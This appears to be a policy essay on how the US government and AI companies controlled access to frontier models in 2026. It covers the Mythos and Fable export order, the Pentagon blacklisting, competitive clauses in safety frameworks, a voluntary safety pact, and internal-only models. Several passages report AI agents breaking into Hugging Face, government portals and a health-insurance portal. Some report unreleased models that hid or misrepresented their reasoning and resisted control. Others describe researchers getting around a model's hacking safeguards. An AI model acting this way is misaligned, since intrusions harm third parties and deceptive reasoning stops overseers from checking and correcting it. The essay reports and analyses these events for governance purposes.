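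AI systems with good values could refuse a ruler's orders, as a soldier does when he refuses to fire on a crowd. The ruler would then still depend on the systems' cooperation, even if no human could refuse him. To show that this works, researchers would need to find that the systems still refuse their owners' unlawful orders after the owners have tried to train the refusal out of them. Even if such systems prevented a coup, people could still have less and less influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that decline to continue even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks.

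## How governments and AI companies have used control over the strongest models

In 2026 the US government and the leading AI companies began deciding, model by model, who could use the most capable systems. There are only a few such decisions to examine, and officials have kept some of the key documents secret. But these decisions are more relevant to the question than evidence about oilfields or satellites, because they show how people have used control over AI itself.

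### Anthropic's head start

Early in 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software. It let only a small group of partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, use the model, for cyber defence. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Fable 5, the version released to the general public on 9 June. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only chosen partners could use it.

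Holding Mythos back probably cost Anthropic sales in the months before it filed to go public, so its restraint is better evidence of concern for the public than if it had given up nothing. But calling a product too powerful to sell also advertises it. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted to scare officials into writing rules that suited it. Kahn (2026) reports this and other criticism in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic could easily have acted out of both public concern and self-interest, since a scheme that made important software safer would also make the company look more responsible than its competitors.

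Anthropic's lead was short. On 30 June it still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But four days earlier, another developer had released its newest models only to a few trusted partners because the government asked it to, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials therefore wanted similar limits on a second company's models less than six months after Anthropic first announced Mythos. The lead gave defenders a few months to repair their software, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do with a lead that nobody could close.

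### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had US and British government testers try to break Fable 5's safeguards, and that a person close to the company told Reuters the US government had approved the release.

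Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before it let any foreign national use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
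| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The general public | Chosen partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved American organisations, with other partners still waiting |

Anthropic could cut off individual customers, but that did not help here because it could not identify which customers belonged to the category the government had chosen.

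Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

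*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later tested eight other models, including older ones of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight could write the same code. If so, the order withheld from Chinese intelligence only what a Chinese company already offered. Officials may have feared that the same trick would unlock more dangerous abilities, but they published no tests showing that it would. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

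The legal basis was new. Lutnick relied partly on a power to temporarily control emerging technologies essential to national security, and partly on a rule that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence when foreign military intelligence might obtain its products. Mayer Brown, a law firm, points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet does not count as an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to bring such use under the controls. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern.

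Anthropic said the order it received gave no details of the danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, which left other developers unsure whether their models might be next. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them, and whether Anthropic had been free to fix the problem before the order. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, which had taken a defensive tool away from American companies and allied countries.

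Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had assessed the risks itself. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because orders of this kind do not need such a review. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", which leaves them much less free to decline.

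Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear what had changed his mind. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised government testers earlier access to some future models, a share of its computing power and help from its staff. These promises may well serve the public, but Anthropic negotiated them out of public view with a government that could have kept its best product off the market.

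Fear of foreign rivals led the US government to withhold a useful technology from allies as well as enemies, much as it did with its chip controls, which gives the necessity claim some support. But that fear does not fully explain the policy. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, pointed out that it wanted to sell advanced chips to China while banning Britain from using the best American models. Within the United States, nobody could contest the government's power over Anthropic, which obeyed the order the same evening. Courts and Congress could have overruled the order, but they work slowly. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, and the government lifted it after eighteen days.

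In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to the directive's lack of checks. Anyone who thinks the danger was urgent could reply that such a process might take longer than an attacker needs. A law could meet both concerns by allowing an immediate order that expires unless officials show their evidence to a judge within a few days.

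### A company that refused the Pentagon

Some people saw the June order as punishment for an earlier quarrel. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which it thought AI was not yet reliable enough to control. In February Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

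Anthropic challenged both designations in court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views on AI. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, which made little sense if officials really feared sabotage. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

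A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, other companies have seen that a refusal can lose them business.

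Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments behave better when they depend on people who can refuse. Anthropic tried to refuse, but the Pentagon did not depend on Anthropic. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Whatever the terms of that agreement, competition between suppliers weakened a private check on the government, because a single supplier would have had a much stronger position.

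Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but not the head of an AI company who decides what their army may do. Defenders of the Pentagon can reasonably say that elected officials and the law should set the limits on how the military uses AI. Anthropic's defenders can reply that existing law was not written for machines that can read everyone's messages or choose their own targets. Until Congress writes new limits, both sides are asking the public to trust their judgement.

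### When a competitor takes fewer precautions

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards its models need. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

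Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards, because its models would add little to the total risk. It promised to be open about that risk and to urge the US government to act. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Companies revise these policies often, so these clauses may not match their current rules.

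Suppose one company has the only model that can help plan a certain kind of attack, and its safeguards prevent 100 attacks a year. A competitor then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. Nearly all the attackers switch to it, and the first company's safeguards now prevent only 5 attacks a year. Dropping them would save money and please customers, and would seem to do little harm. But if every other company reasons the same way, none of them will have safeguards. Persuading the least careful company to add them would then no longer help much, since attackers could use another company's model.

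These clauses are unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken restraint, because the companies wrote them. But they only permit a company to relax its safeguards, and it may never do so. They also matter only where the law lets companies choose their own safeguards. A regulator that required the same safeguards of every company would remove this reason to relax them without removing any competitors.

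Competition may already have affected how carefully companies test. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, employees warned managers that the company was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to a New York Times investigation described in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). A company without competitors would still have had investors who wanted products, but it could have postponed a release without losing customers to rivals.

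### A promise to self-police

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to take four steps:

- adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- give a team the job of preventing models from breaking into computer systems;
- hire an independent outside auditor to assess the controls;
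- set up a committee of the board of directors to receive the auditor's reports.

The commitment is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its text allows the steps to be made law later, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The Straits Times reports that Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Görgen objects that nobody had defined the board's membership or powers, and that no public authority would receive the auditors' reports.

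Outside auditors could still do some good, because directors who have read a warning find it harder to claim ignorance if somebody sues. But an auditor who reports only to the company's own board cannot block or punish anything. The directors answer to shareholders, who may lose money if the company slows down while its competitors do not. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society at Harvard, argued that reducing the danger would take legal liability, regulation and a change to the competition itself.

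The companies' record on reporting incidents gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI did not notice that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the US financial regulator; researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it. OpenAI learned in August that another agent had entered Australia's public health insurance portal, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A few days later, it published a list of incidents that omitted the case. A duty to report to a public authority would at least have made such delays punishable.

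### Altman's three endgames

In October, OpenAI head Sam Altman reportedly described to employees three ways control of superintelligence might end up. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) relays this account from the news site The Information. The last two columns of this table show how the distinction between rivals and checks applies to each outcome.

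| Endgame | Who builds the strongest AI | Rivals | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An international inspection agency | Several companies | They remain | Common safety rules, audits before release and independent verification |
| A merged international project | One consortium that supplies its member countries | Only countries or companies that stay outside | Whatever powers the members keep |
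| One dominant developer | A company whose AI improves itself | It disables or starves them | Only those it chooses to accept |

Altman preferred the inspection agency. He called the third endgame "terrible", even though his own company might be the one to dominate. But he gave up nothing by rejecting a monopoly that nobody yet has, and any competitor would say the same in public whether or not it meant it. He also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors. A company can want inspections and still develop its models as fast as it can until they exist. If every company does this, the race will continue even though none of their leaders wants the outcome.

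Letting inspectors in before competitors did would be better evidence of his preference. The companies have taken a smaller step in that direction. Since July, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint body to set standards for frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. According to Görgen, Altman told employees that the companies would have to create it without the government. The companies would then write the rules for their own inspection, including those on reporting incidents.

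### Models that stay inside

By November, the debate had shifted to models the public might never use. Mills (2026) interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that researchers had found the unreleased models very hard to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. The companies' staff and other researchers were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

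Keeping a dangerous model away from the public prevents many kinds of misuse, but not accidents. Unreleased models caused some of the worst incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

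Internal use also changes who gains from a model. An unreleased version of Claude has already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Everyone can read the proof, but only Anthropic decides which problem the model works on next. If a company also uses such models to build their successors, customers and competitors will fall further behind without knowing by how much. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned about this exclusive access, which could arise from honest safety concerns. In that case, Cotra's proposed duty to sell internal models would require a company to release models that its employees consider too dangerous.

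Outsiders find faults that insiders miss. If 20 independent teams examine a released model and each has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 88 percent. If the company keeps the model to itself and two of its own teams look, each with a 20 percent chance because they know the model better, the combined chance is only 36 percent. Because attackers also search released models, a company could admit a dozen vetted outside teams instead of publishing everything, and let them report serious flaws to a public authority.

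The arrangements of 2026 mostly depend on a company planning to release its model. Trump's executive order invited companies to share models before publishing them, and Anthropic promised the government access to important models before "broad release". A company that never plans to release a model could keep it out of both. Lutnick's order went further. It stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models at work, and the department could try to apply the same power to a model that no customer has seen. But officials would have to know that the model existed and what it could do, which would require inspectors, the company's cooperation or employees willing to talk.
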